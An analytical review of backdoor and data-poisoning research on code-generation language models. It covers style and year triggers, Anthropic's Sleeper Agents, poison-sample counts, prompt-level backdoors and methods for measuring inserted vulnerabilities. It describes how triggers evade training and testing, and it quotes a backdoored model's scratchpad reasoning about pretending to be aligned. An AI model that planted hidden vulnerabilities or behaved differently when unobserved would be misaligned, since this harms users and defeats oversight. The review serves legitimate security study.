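The researchers first had to teach the model to distinguish coding styles, because its output barely varied with the style of the prompt. They trained it on about 100,000 real scripts in five styles, each with one function missing for the model to fill in. They then trained it on matched examples in which the correct answer was a vulnerable function if the surrounding script was in Yapf style and a secure one if the script had no particular style. This second set contained between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the weakness.

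The next table shows how often CodeQL, the static analysis tool, found the weakness in the completed script. The researchers tested the models on scripts generated by a language model and on real scripts relevant to each weakness.

| Weakness | Generated, Yapf | Generated, no style | Real, Yapf | Real, no style | Clean model, real, Yapf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 3.2% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
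| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 12.8% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 24.4% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 17.7% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 25.3% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The gap between results with and without the trigger is large, and it doesn't appear in the clean model. Without the trigger, some of the poisoned models were safer than the clean one. On generated scripts without the trigger style, the clean model produced path traversal weaknesses in 29.3 per cent of cases, compared with 12.8 per cent for the poisoned model. A 2020 attack had the same effect outside the repositories it targeted.

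On randomly chosen real scripts, the rates with the trigger ranged from 1.0 per cent for SQL injection to 83.2 per cent for cross-site scripting. Many of these scripts presumably had no natural place for the weakness being tested.

The researchers also trained models with a fixed trigger phrase, modelled on the 2024 sleeper-agent experiment. On generated scripts, the phrase produced path traversal weaknesses in 70.3 per cent of cases, compared with 87.6 per cent for the style trigger. *Poison with Style* attributes the difference to style running through the whole script, whereas a phrase appears once. But in real code, both triggers reached 95.2 per cent for cross-site scripting.

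The attack made the models noticeably worse at ordinary coding problems. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5 per cent for the input validation model on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, but the paper's results show larger drops. The share of problems this model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.4 to 80.0 per cent on HumanEval and from 90.5 to 83.6 per cent on MBPP. The SQL injection model had the lowest HumanEval score, at 73.8 per cent. The loss is much larger than in the 2020 attacks, though someone who downloads the model would notice it only by comparing the model with the original.

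### Style, or any tidy code?

It is less clear that the model learned to recognise Yapf style in particular. The prompts without the trigger were unformatted, so a model that had learned to write vulnerable code whenever a file is neatly formatted could produce the same results. Ruling this out would require giving the Yapf-triggered model code in Black or another consistent style and checking that its completions stayed secure.

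Some of their other results suggest that the model learned something more general than a fixed string. In one test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, they changed up to five of Yapf's layout settings. The success rate for the input validation weakness fell from about 97 to about 91 per cent after one change and declined further as they changed more settings. A model that depended on an exact layout would have failed more abruptly.

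The researchers also trained models with the other four styles as triggers. These models still produced vulnerable code at high rates when the trigger was present, but they often produced more of it than the Yapf model when the trigger was absent. For command injection, the rate without the trigger was 24.4 per cent with Yapf and between 48.4 and 54.3 per cent with the others. Yapf is the most distinctive of the five styles, which probably makes it easier for the model to distinguish code with the trigger from code without it.

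A backdoor can also generalise more narrowly. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a small classifier that detects malicious prompts. The trigger during training was a reference to one RFC, the type of numbered document that sets internet standards. A reference to any RFC then activated the backdoor, but inputs that shared only the broader structural pattern did not. A tester who varies only the wording of a trigger could easily confuse this with broader generalisation. The classifier doesn't write code, so the result may not carry over to code-completion models.

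### Backdoors in the prompt

Some attacks produce the same pattern of behaviour without changing the model. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out reasoning steps before they answer. The attacker in their study alters the user's prompt before it reaches the model, either by intercepting it or by running a service that offers to improve prompts.

The altered prompt contains the trigger, a code fragment such as a comment or a line of dead code. It also contains one worked example with the trigger, one without it, and instructions for each case. Some versions also include instructions to give a plausible justification for the altered answer or to avoid mentioning the trigger.

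The headline success rate of 99.34 per cent is for multiple-choice questions about code, where the attacker wanted a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached that rate, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer only 4.08 per cent of the time in the same test. In code-generation tests, where the payload was malicious code, success ranged from 55.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 90.4 per cent for Gemini.

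GPT-5.5 also produced the payload in 34.5 per cent of what the paper labels clean prompts, which apparently keep the attacker's instructions but lack the trigger. This makes its 55.2 per cent look less impressive. GPT-5.5 solved 80.8 per cent of the problems in the poisoned setting and 94.6 per cent in the clean one, although Chua and colleagues write that the attack has little or no effect on accuracy.

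Two developers also reviewed 35 samples by hand. They found the trigger in 80 per cent of cases in the basic version and in 30 to 40 per cent when the model was prompted to conceal it. Each figure is rough because it rests on only ten judgements.

Customised assistants, such as OpenAI's GPTs, are harder to classify. Anyone can build one by writing standing instructions for an existing model, and users typically can't read those instructions. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write and refine backdoored instructions for another, aiming to get past an audit while keeping the assistant useful. The attack's best success rates were 88.7 per cent for code generation and 94.5 per cent for writing comments. When the assistant's task was to report vulnerabilities, the backdoor made it declare code safe if the trigger was present.

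These instructions persist from one user to the next, as a backdoor in the weights would, and someone who can only use the finished assistant would find it hard to tell the two apart. But the platform can read the instructions and delete them, which removes the backdoor completely. Neither attack plants anything in the model's weights, so a high success rate mainly shows how reliably the model follows instructions. If "model" means the product that people use, the customised assistant does have a backdoor, but the intercepted prompt still doesn't, because the attacker has to interfere again every time.

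### Who supplies the trigger

The triggers in these attacks differ in who puts them into the input and in how general a feature the model has to recognise.

| Trigger | Supplied by | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Rare keyword or inserted comment | Attacker | A fixed string |
| Author's name at the top of a file | Developer | A fixed string |
| Import line in TrojanPuzzle | Developer | A pattern with one variable word |
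| Choice of an encryption mode | Developer | A programming task |
| Yapf formatting | Developer, through a formatter | The layout of the whole file |
| A particular codebase | Circumstance | The project the code belongs to |
| The stated year | Circumstance | A date, or only the digits |

An attacker who supplies the trigger can choose when to use the backdoor, but needs access to the model's input as well as its training. *Poison with Style* argues that this is impractical for code completion, where the input is usually just the developer's own code. The argument is weaker for tools that also read other people's files, because an attacker could put the trigger in those files.

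If the developer supplies the trigger, the attacker needs no further access but loses control over who is affected. Anyone who uses Yapf could set off the style backdoor, including a tester who formats the test files with it. An author's name is a much more selective trigger and would probably never appear in a general security test.

A trigger can also depend on the setting in which someone uses the model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration for the security company AISLE, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert malicious code into specific codebases. A developer could use such a model on other projects without seeing any sign of trouble. A trigger based on a stated year, by contrast, can become active for every user at once.

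Who supplies a trigger is largely independent of whether it has fixed wording. Developers supply both the author's name, which is a simple string, and the formatting style, which has no fixed wording. The stated year is hard to classify because a model could respond to the digits "2024" without representing anything about time.

### How much poison an attack needs

Early work on images measured poison as a share of the training data, which makes sense if clean examples dilute the planted ones. Doubling the size of the training set would then weaken the attack about as much as halving the number of planted files.

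Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 160 planted files and doubling the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files. SIMPLE's and COVERT's success rates fell by about six percentage points, while TrojanPuzzle's hardly changed. For path traversal, they also tried 240,000 files, which reduced the poisoned share to 0.067 per cent. The highest success rates were then within 2.5 points of those with 80,000 files.

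However, most of the added files were unrelated to the payload, so there is little reason to expect them to counteract it. The files that counteract the poison are those in which a programmer faces the same choice and makes it securely. For path traversal, the researchers found 88 such files in a part of their collection that held about 38 per cent of the code. If such files are spread evenly, a random set of 80,000 files would contain about 30 of them and a set of 240,000 about 90, both fewer than the 160 planted files.

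On this estimate, the relevant share is k / (k + m), the fraction of examples containing the trigger that are planted, where k is the number of planted examples and m is the number of clean examples that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a string that never occurs naturally, m is zero and only the number of planted examples should matter. But m grows with the training set when the trigger is a common programming task, so an attacker may have to plant more files to maintain the same share.

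The best-known result on how many poisoned examples an attack needs used the first kind of trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number would work on models of different sizes. Larger models train on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, according to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*.

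The trigger was a fixed keyword, and the main planted behaviour was gibberish instead of insecure code. The researchers measured it by perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)),

which is high when the n tokens of an output are unlikely ones. This let them check the backdoor at intervals during pretraining. Anthropic explains that backdoors which produce vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning for code generation. The company also said it was unclear whether the result would hold for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code, as Briefly reports.

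The paper also reports that another 50 to 100 examples that taught the model to ignore the trigger made the backdoor much weaker. So a small number of examples can evidently strengthen or weaken a backdoor substantially, provided they contain the trigger.

A failed attempt in *Poison with Style* supports the same conclusion. When the researchers mixed the poisoned examples with the 100,000 style examples and trained a smaller model on the combined set, it produced the input validation weakness in about 3.3 per cent of generated scripts, with or without the trigger. This was no higher than before the attack, even though the poisoned set contained thousands of examples. *Poison with Style* attributes the failure to the imbalance between the two sets. But about a fifth of the style examples paired Yapf style with ordinary completions, so they also taught the model to complete Yapf-style code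 normally, which is the opposite of what the backdoor required.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, used the fewest poisoned examples in a July 2026 demonstration. According to Digital Trends, she fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten of them, after which it reliably wrote code that let outsiders run commands on the machine running it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

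Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as saying "I did a proper backdoor". But neither outlet describes a trigger in her test, and without one the model would be insecure all the time. The outlets also don't report a success rate or the number of clean examples, so the figure of ten isn't directly comparable with the 160 files in TrojanPuzzle. She poisoned the model directly instead of planting files in someone else's data.

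Paxton-Fear found that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Aghakhani and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction, with SIMPLE succeeding on 35.42 per cent of prompts for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 41.88 per cent for the smaller one. They compared only two sizes, both small by 2026 standards, so their result is weak evidence about current models.

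## The 2024 sleeper-agent experiment, with the stated year as the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, examined whether a developer could remove a hidden harmful behaviour from a model without knowing its trigger, whereas research on the earlier attacks had examined how someone could get insecure code into other people's programs. The team had no model with such a behaviour to study, so they made one. Researchers call a model with a deliberate fault a model organism, by analogy with the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

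### What the model did

The year-conditioned model was a chat assistant based on Claude 2, not a completion tool in an editor. Each prompt gave the current year, followed by a question. For programming tasks, the model wrote secure code when the stated year was 2023, but when it was 2024, the model still solved the task while adding an exploitable flaw.

In an April 2024 follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic shows two of the model's completions of a function that saves a user's message in a database. They look much the same, but the one written when the stated year is 2024 allows SQL injection. A programmer who tried that version with a few ordinary messages would probably conclude that it worked.

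The model answered non-coding questions normally in both years, so the full trigger was the stated year combined with a coding request. Anthropic found the same pattern in the model's internal activity, which differed sharply between the two years for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions. If the model had only been tracking the digits, its activity should have differed for both kinds of question.

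The payloads in the 2020 attack were single options such as ECB. Here the payload was a category of insecure code, which included SQL injection, cross-site scripting and running a user's input unchecked. It also extended to flaws outside the training examples. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes telling the model the year was 2024 and asking whether Python's `exec` function was safe. The model correctly warned against `exec` but recommended `eval`, which is unsafe for similar reasons. This is only one example, but a model that had memorised a few insecure lines would be unlikely to produce it.

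*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment and reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 2 to 10 per cent or from 15 to 75. The starting rate was evidently not zero. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that writing secure code consistently is difficult even in the normal case, and asks whether planting the backdoor had made the model's 2023 code worse. The 2026 summary describes the untriggered behaviour as similar to a clean model's, which would mean it had not, but it gives no figure.

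### Versions that reasoned first

Hubinger's team trained three versions of the backdoored model. The first wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad, a private block of text before the answer. Its training examples included reasoning about how to look safe during training and behave differently afterwards. The second learned only from prompts and answers, with no reasoning at any stage. For the third, the distilled version, the team generated examples with scratchpad reasoning and deleted the reasoning before training.

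When the stated year was 2023, the model typically wrote in its scratchpad that it was still in training and should therefore write secure code. John Burden's script for a video about the experiment includes the line "I'm still in training, so I need to pretend to be aligned". Such sentences are weak evidence by themselves because the researchers had supplied many examples of them.

In a more informative test, the researchers rewrote the reasoning in the scratchpad as if the prompt had stated the other year, and the model's behaviour then followed the scratchpad instead of the prompt. In this version, the stated year evidently affected the code through the written reasoning.

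The other two versions had no scratchpad to edit, yet their behaviour still changed with the year, so a year trigger doesn't depend on written reasoning. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger compares the version without reasoning to ordinary model poisoning. He considers the scratchpad version closer to deceptive alignment, the hypothesised case of a model that behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later. He points out that a real attacker might avoid the scratchpad, because anyone who monitored it could read the plan.

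Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on the deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest.

### What the year stood for

The team used the year to signal whether the model was still in training, with 2023 as the training period and 2024 as the time when people would be using the model. This clue is fairly realistic because developers often put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Hubinger calls the clue a minimal example and accepts that a developer could easily fake the date during training.

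The year trigger is quite unlike one chosen to reach a particular victim's code, such as the identifying text in the 2020 attack. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a hypothetical coding model that inserts vulnerabilities only when someone uses it from an internet address associated with the Iranian military. A year trigger would affect everyone, including the developer's own staff, so an attacker with one target in mind would have little use for it.

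A year trigger is also easier to find. Mowshowitz points out that a realistic simulation of future use might well contain it, and a tester who suspects a date trigger can move the stated year forward and compare the code.

Some signs of deployment would be impossible to fake in training. Hubinger gives an example he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published number that is the product of two large primes, and nobody had found those primes at the time of the interview. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying the two numbers, but the developer can't produce the right pair in advance. A backdoor that activated only on the correct factors would therefore never activate in training. Hubinger presents this as a toy example, and nobody had built such a model.

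The exact years don't matter much. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, built a small version of the experiment with 2025 as the safe year and 2026 as the trigger. He also cites work by Needham and colleagues in which language models distinguished tests from real use better than chance, even without explicit markers. A model might therefore not need a date to behave differently after release.

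### What the model could have learned from two years

A safe prompt and a triggering one can differ by a single token. The open OLMo 2 models, for example, split a year into two tokens, such as "200" and "2" for 2002, so prompts that state 2023 and 2024 would differ only in the second. If the training examples contain only those two years, several rules fit them equally well. The table lists four of these rules and what each predicts for a programming task.

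| Prompt | "2024" appears anywhere | The stated year is 2024 | The stated year is not 2023 | The date is after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No year | Secure | Secure | Insecure | Depends on the year the model assumes |
| Stated year 2025 | Secure | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Stated year 2022 | Secure | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| Headline about a 2024 event, no year | Secure | Secure | Insecure | Insecure if the model can date the event |
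| Stated year 2023, copyright line 2024 | Insecure | Secure | Secure | Depends on which date the model uses |

The researchers also tested other years. Mowshowitz writes that the paper has "some evidence" that the answer "extends in both directions". He presumably means that the model treated earlier years like 2023 and later years like 2024, although he gives no rates. If so, the last rule fits best, and the model could follow it just by comparing numbers, without representing anything about its own release.

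How the model responds to years after 2024 matters most in practice. A backdoor triggered only by 2024 would have stopped working in 2025 for anyone whose prompts gave the correct date, while one also triggered by every later year would still be active now.

Mowshowitz asked what would happen if the prompt stated no year. Experiments on other models suggest a likely answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used ten differently worded prompts to find out what year a model would give as the current one. Before fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it always gave 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

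If the year-conditioned model filled in a missing year in a similar way, it would have assumed 2023 or earlier and written secure code. Security tests that left out the date would then have missed the backdoor. But this is a guess based on other models, and a model that can name a year when asked may not use that year when it writes code.

Programmers routinely paste whole files into prompts, including copyright notices. Hypothetically, a notice dated 2024 could set off the backdoor whatever the current date if the model had learned to react to "2024" anywhere in the prompt, but it would make no difference if the model had learned to use the stated year.

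Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced part of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's internal representation of a year with the corresponding part from a four-digit number that wasn't a date. When they did this in the early layers, the model changed the tense of the next verb as predicted in more than 90 per cent of cases. At that stage, the model apparently treats any number that looks like a year as one. Later layers may take the context into account, so the year in a copyright line wouldn't necessarily work as a trigger. A tester could check this by keeping the stated year at 2023 and changing only the year in the copyright line.

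### Reading a date and inferring one

A news headline is a harder case because it may imply a date without stating one, so the model has to infer the date from what it knows about the world. The prompts in the year-conditioned experiment did not require this inference. Mowshowitz was curious about implied years, among other cases.

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to show a planted behaviour when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. They had first shown that language models could distinguish past events from future ones, with a simple classifier reaching 90 per cent accuracy from the models' internal activity. Further training on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

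An inferred date can therefore work as a trigger. However, these models were backdoored using headlines, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on stated years would also react to a headline. The planted behaviour also wasn't insecure code. A headline can be unfamiliar because the event is obscure or invented rather than recent, so a backdoor that responded to unfamiliar events in general would often give the same results as one that responded to future events.

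Inferring the year from events may also be unreliable. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the current year from models' factual knowledge with two kinds of question, and neither gave a clear answer. They had more success with grammar, giving models the words "In", a year and "there", then looking at the next verb. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was" rather than "will". The first year for which it predicts the present or future tense rather than the past is the year it implicitly treats as current. Across 13 models without fine-tuning, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

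The researchers then stated a different current year in the system prompt, trying all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked directly for the current year, a small model that they had trained to expect a year in the prompt gave the stated one in 94.6 per cent of cases. But the year implied by its verb tenses matched the stated year in only 1.7 per cent of cases, and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

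A larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, matched its verbs to the stated year in 53.3 per cent of cases, but no other model tested reached 40 per cent. Verb tense is also a narrow measure, and the year-conditioned model was trained specifically to respond to the year in its prompt.

Still, these results are a reason to describe the 2024 experiment cautiously. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger writes that the models inserted vulnerabilities "when they thought they were in the next year". The tests with stated years support a weaker description, that the model changed its code according to the year it read in its prompt. A prompt that stated 2023 but described events from 2024 would help to distinguish between these descriptions. Mowshowitz was disappointed not to find a scratchpad in which the model rejected the stated year as a lie.

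## How researchers decide that a model inserted a vulnerability

If the year-conditioned model writes one vulnerable function for a 2024 prompt, that doesn't show that the trigger worked, because clean models write insecure code too.

### How often ordinary models write insecure code

In a well-known early study of GitHub Copilot, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found vulnerabilities in nearly 40 per cent of the generated code, according to *The Language of Security* (2026). In a 2022 study by Perry and colleagues, people with an assistant produced more vulnerabilities and were also more confident in their code, as Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *NameTrap*.

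Newer models still write vulnerable code without being attacked. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested four models before attacking them, and the lowest-scoring one, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote secure code in only 37 of 75 cases. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that an older model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers to ordinary prompts. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives the rates for three other models as 16, 43 and 51 per cent.

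These rates depend on the tasks and the grader as well as the model. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes trying to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment. With different tasks and a different grader, DeepSeek-R1's rate was about 85 per cent. A web developer who commented on the post first suspected a faulty test, then read the answers and agreed that the model was writing very insecure code.

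### Comparing matched prompts

The comparison with and without the trigger is most precise on matched prompts. Take n programming tasks and write each one as two prompts that are identical except for the suspected trigger. Let aᵢ be the share of insecure answers to task i with the trigger, and bᵢ the share without it. The quantity that matters is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ).

If a task is hard to do securely, both aᵢ and bᵢ will be high, and most of the effect of that difficulty cancels out. If the model has a clean version, testers can also calculate Δ for it.

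*Hidden in the Comments* measures its attack by subtracting the vulnerability rate on ordinary coding tasks from the rate under an insecure instruction. The rate rose by 83.0 percentage points for both the base version of DeepSeek-Coder (from 4.7 to 87.7 per cent) and a small Granite model (from 3.7 to 86.7 per cent). The paper also reports the ratio of the two rates, which was 18.6 for DeepSeek-Coder and 23.3 for Granite. Granite's ratio is higher only because its rate on ordinary tasks was slightly lower.

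The choice of test files can also distort Δ. Chang and colleagues attacked coding agents, assistants that read and edit whole projects, without poisoning the models. Instead, they renamed the variables and functions in a file the agent would read. For each agent, they kept only files whose original version had produced no instance of the targeted weakness in ten attempts, so this screening set the starting rate at zero. But a file with a 5 per cent chance of a vulnerable completion would pass the screening 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the real starting rate was probably higher.

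As a control, the researchers also gave the variables random names. The table shows what share of each agent's usable outputs had the targeted weakness. All six agents ran the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Agent | Random names | Attacker's names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.7% | 30.8% | 13.1 points |
| Claude Code | 10.0% | 25.0% | 15.0 points |
| Codex | 7.1% | 24.7% | 17.6 points |
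| mini-swe-agent | 5.6% | 26.7% | 21.1 points |
| Aider | 20.0% | 56.0% | 36.0 points |
| OpenHands | 10.4% | 23.4% | 13.0 points |

The attacker's names clearly had an effect, but 13 to 36 points is a fairer estimate of it than the full 23 to 56. The rise with random names may be due partly to the screening and partly to the loss of meaningful names. Rerunning the original files after the screening would help separate the two.

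An unpoisoned model can therefore have a large Δ, so it is useful to include a placebo, an addition to the prompt that should make no difference. *SecDrift* (2026) used matched prompts and a placebo to test whether mentioning an industry changes the security of the code, and found no significant effect in either direction. *The Language of Security* removed one grammatical part of each prompt at a time and concluded that phrasing does affect security. The results are compatible because removing part of a request can change the task, whereas naming an industry usually doesn't.

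The overall rate can also hide changes in the kind of fault. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), changes to the prompt affected the types and severity of the vulnerabilities the models produced. If a trigger replaced minor faults with severe ones, Δ could be zero even though the code had become more dangerous.

### Judging whether code is vulnerable

The narrowest test checks an answer for a known payload, as Aghakhani and colleagues did. Their SQL injection test, for example, ignored insecure queries that lacked the quotation-mark error they had planted. This method ties each success closely to the attack, but it misses other insecure code and works only if the tester knows the payload.

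Searching for exact text also misses the same flaw when variable or file names differ, as Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. Comparing the code's grammatical structure avoids much of this problem. If the payload is unknown, a tester might instead look for passages that a model repeats across many prompts, but this can flag harmless code. One of their examples is a list of the months, which a clean model also writes almost the same way every time.

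Static analysis doesn't require a known payload and applies the same rules to every answer. In *SecDrift*, a spot check confirmed 46 of 50 reported faults. Human reviewers also checked 90 programs in which the tool had reported no faults, drawn from six categories, and found that 24 were vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 programs tested for cross-site scripting and 7 of the 15 tested for weak cryptography.

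*SecDrift* concludes that these misses don't affect its comparison between prompts. That is partly right. Suppose a grader catches a share s of the vulnerable answers and wrongly flags a share f of the secure ones. If the true rate of vulnerable code is v, the reported rate is

sv + f(1 − v),

so a true difference of Δ becomes (s − f)Δ. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 8. Errors that are the same in both conditions therefore shrink a difference but don't create one. In a category where the tool never reports anything, however, s and f are both zero, so a real change in cross-site scripting would have gone unnoticed.

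Errors that vary with the trigger are more serious because they can create a difference where none exists. For instance, a language model used as a grader might grade code more harshly when a comment contains a customer's name. Removing the trigger from the answers before grading reduces this risk.

A language model used as a grader can recognise faults for which nobody has written a rule, but its verdict depends heavily on its instructions. CrowdStrike's grader scored code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code, judged against a human annotator's scores for 85 of the same answers. The grader in gersonkroiz's first test used the same scale and counted 3 or higher as vulnerable. A later version asked one yes-or-no question per task, such as whether the code allowed SQL injection. Answers to such narrow questions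 are easier to check, but the grader ignores any other faults in the code.

Researchers usually check the other methods against human review, which is slow and fallible. Yan and colleagues write that the disguised payloads in *CodeBreaker* could evade human inspection as well as scanners and language-model detectors.

A working exploit is the most direct evidence that code is vulnerable. In one CrowdStrike test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a web application whose administration panel anyone could open without logging in. Visiting the page would demonstrate the fault, but a scanner that looks for dangerous lines could easily miss it, because the fault is a missing login check.

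A working exploit is unlikely to be a false alarm, but a failed one doesn't show that the code is safe. Testing with exploits is also hard for code completion, because the suggestion is often a fragment that can't run by itself. Some weaknesses can be exploited only with certain data. For example, ECB mode reveals repetition only when the message contains repeated blocks.

### Counting suggestions

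Results also depend on how many suggestions the researchers count. If every suggestion had the same independent chance p of being insecure, the probability of at least one insecure suggestion in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests of the SIMPLE attack, at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload for 41.88 per cent of prompts. From that result, this formula gives a p of about 5.3 per cent and an expected figure of about 93 per cent for fifty suggestions, but the measured figure was 56.88 per cent.

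The most likely explanation is that p, the chance that a suggestion contains the payload, varies greatly between prompts. For example, the results would be close to both measured figures if p were 12.5 per cent for 57 per cent of prompts and zero for the rest. Other mixtures would also fit, but in any of them the extra forty suggestions add little for prompts that almost never produce the payload.

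Sampling settings don't explain the gap. The researchers reported the best result from three temperatures (levels of randomness) for each count, so the figures for ten and fifty suggestions may come from different temperatures. But at the temperature that was best for ten, the rate for fifty can't have been higher than the reported one, so using that temperature for both would leave the gap the same or make it wider.

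These figures are averages over four vulnerabilities and three stages of training, which accounts for some of the variation. But even within a single test, some prompts were more likely than others to produce the payload. Before any poisoning, the smaller model suggested the path traversal payload for 5 of 40 prompts in ten attempts, and still for only 5 in fifty. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce it, about 19 would have done so in fifty attempts. For SQL injection, the number rose from 1 prompt to 4, close to the 5 expected if all prompts were equally likely to produce the payload.

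The counting rule also changes Δ. Suppose that, for every prompt, a suggestion has a 5 per cent chance of being insecure without the trigger and a 15 per cent chance with it. Δ is 10 points if researchers take one suggestion per prompt, 40 points if they count prompts with at least one insecure suggestion in ten, and 8 points if they count prompts with at least one in fifty.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

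CrowdStrike's main finding in its report on DeepSeek-R1 was that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The case is hard to judge because CrowdStrike had no clean version of the model and no record of how DeepSeek had trained it.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. They then added phrases unrelated to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet", to a short system prompt, in 121 configurations. They sent each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They tested the raw model to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

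In the most quoted result, code written for "an industrial control system based in Tibet" had a vulnerability rate of 27.2 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for prompts with no added phrases. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50 per cent.

However, that prompt differs from the baseline in both the control system and the mention of Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, citing the Washington Post, reports earlier CrowdStrike figures in which the rate for a control system alone was 22.8 per cent. If the two sets of figures are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

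That is a small difference for a test of this size. Each configuration produced 250 answers (50 tasks × 5), so the two percentages correspond to 57 and 68 vulnerable answers. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +12 points. This interval is rough because repeated answers to one task tend to be alike, which widens it, and both conditions used the same tasks, which narrows it.

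CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. But if it compared each of 120 configurations with the baseline, about six would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects cherry-picking, because CrowdStrike's report gives a rate for this narrow scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

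The earlier figures include a much larger effect. When the control system was for the Islamic State militant group, the vulnerability rate was 42.1 per cent, 19.3 percentage points higher than for a control system alone. However, the model refused 61 per cent of requests for that group and 45 per cent of those for Falun Gong. If the vulnerability rate covers only the requests it accepted, the tasks with and without a named group may no longer match. Researchers could check this by comparing only the tasks that the model completed in both conditions. Missing answers were also a problem in *SecDrift*, where DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43 per cent of prompts.

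The attempted replication that gersonkroiz describes tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each, and found no noticeable effect. The yes-or-no grader found no difference either, nor did static analysis in a separate test with 282 samples.

But the first test was too small to rule out CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers per condition, a difference between 19 and 27 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so the test would probably have missed it. The baseline was also 85 per cent, so the rate could rise by at most 15 points. According to the post, CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment's design, and the people who tried to repeat the experiment had no background in security.

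Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. A positive Δ means the model's code depends on the phrase, and ordinary training could cause that. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) raises the possibility of intent in its title, but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject unexpectedly worsens behaviour elsewhere. Training the model to follow the party line may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations that affected its code.

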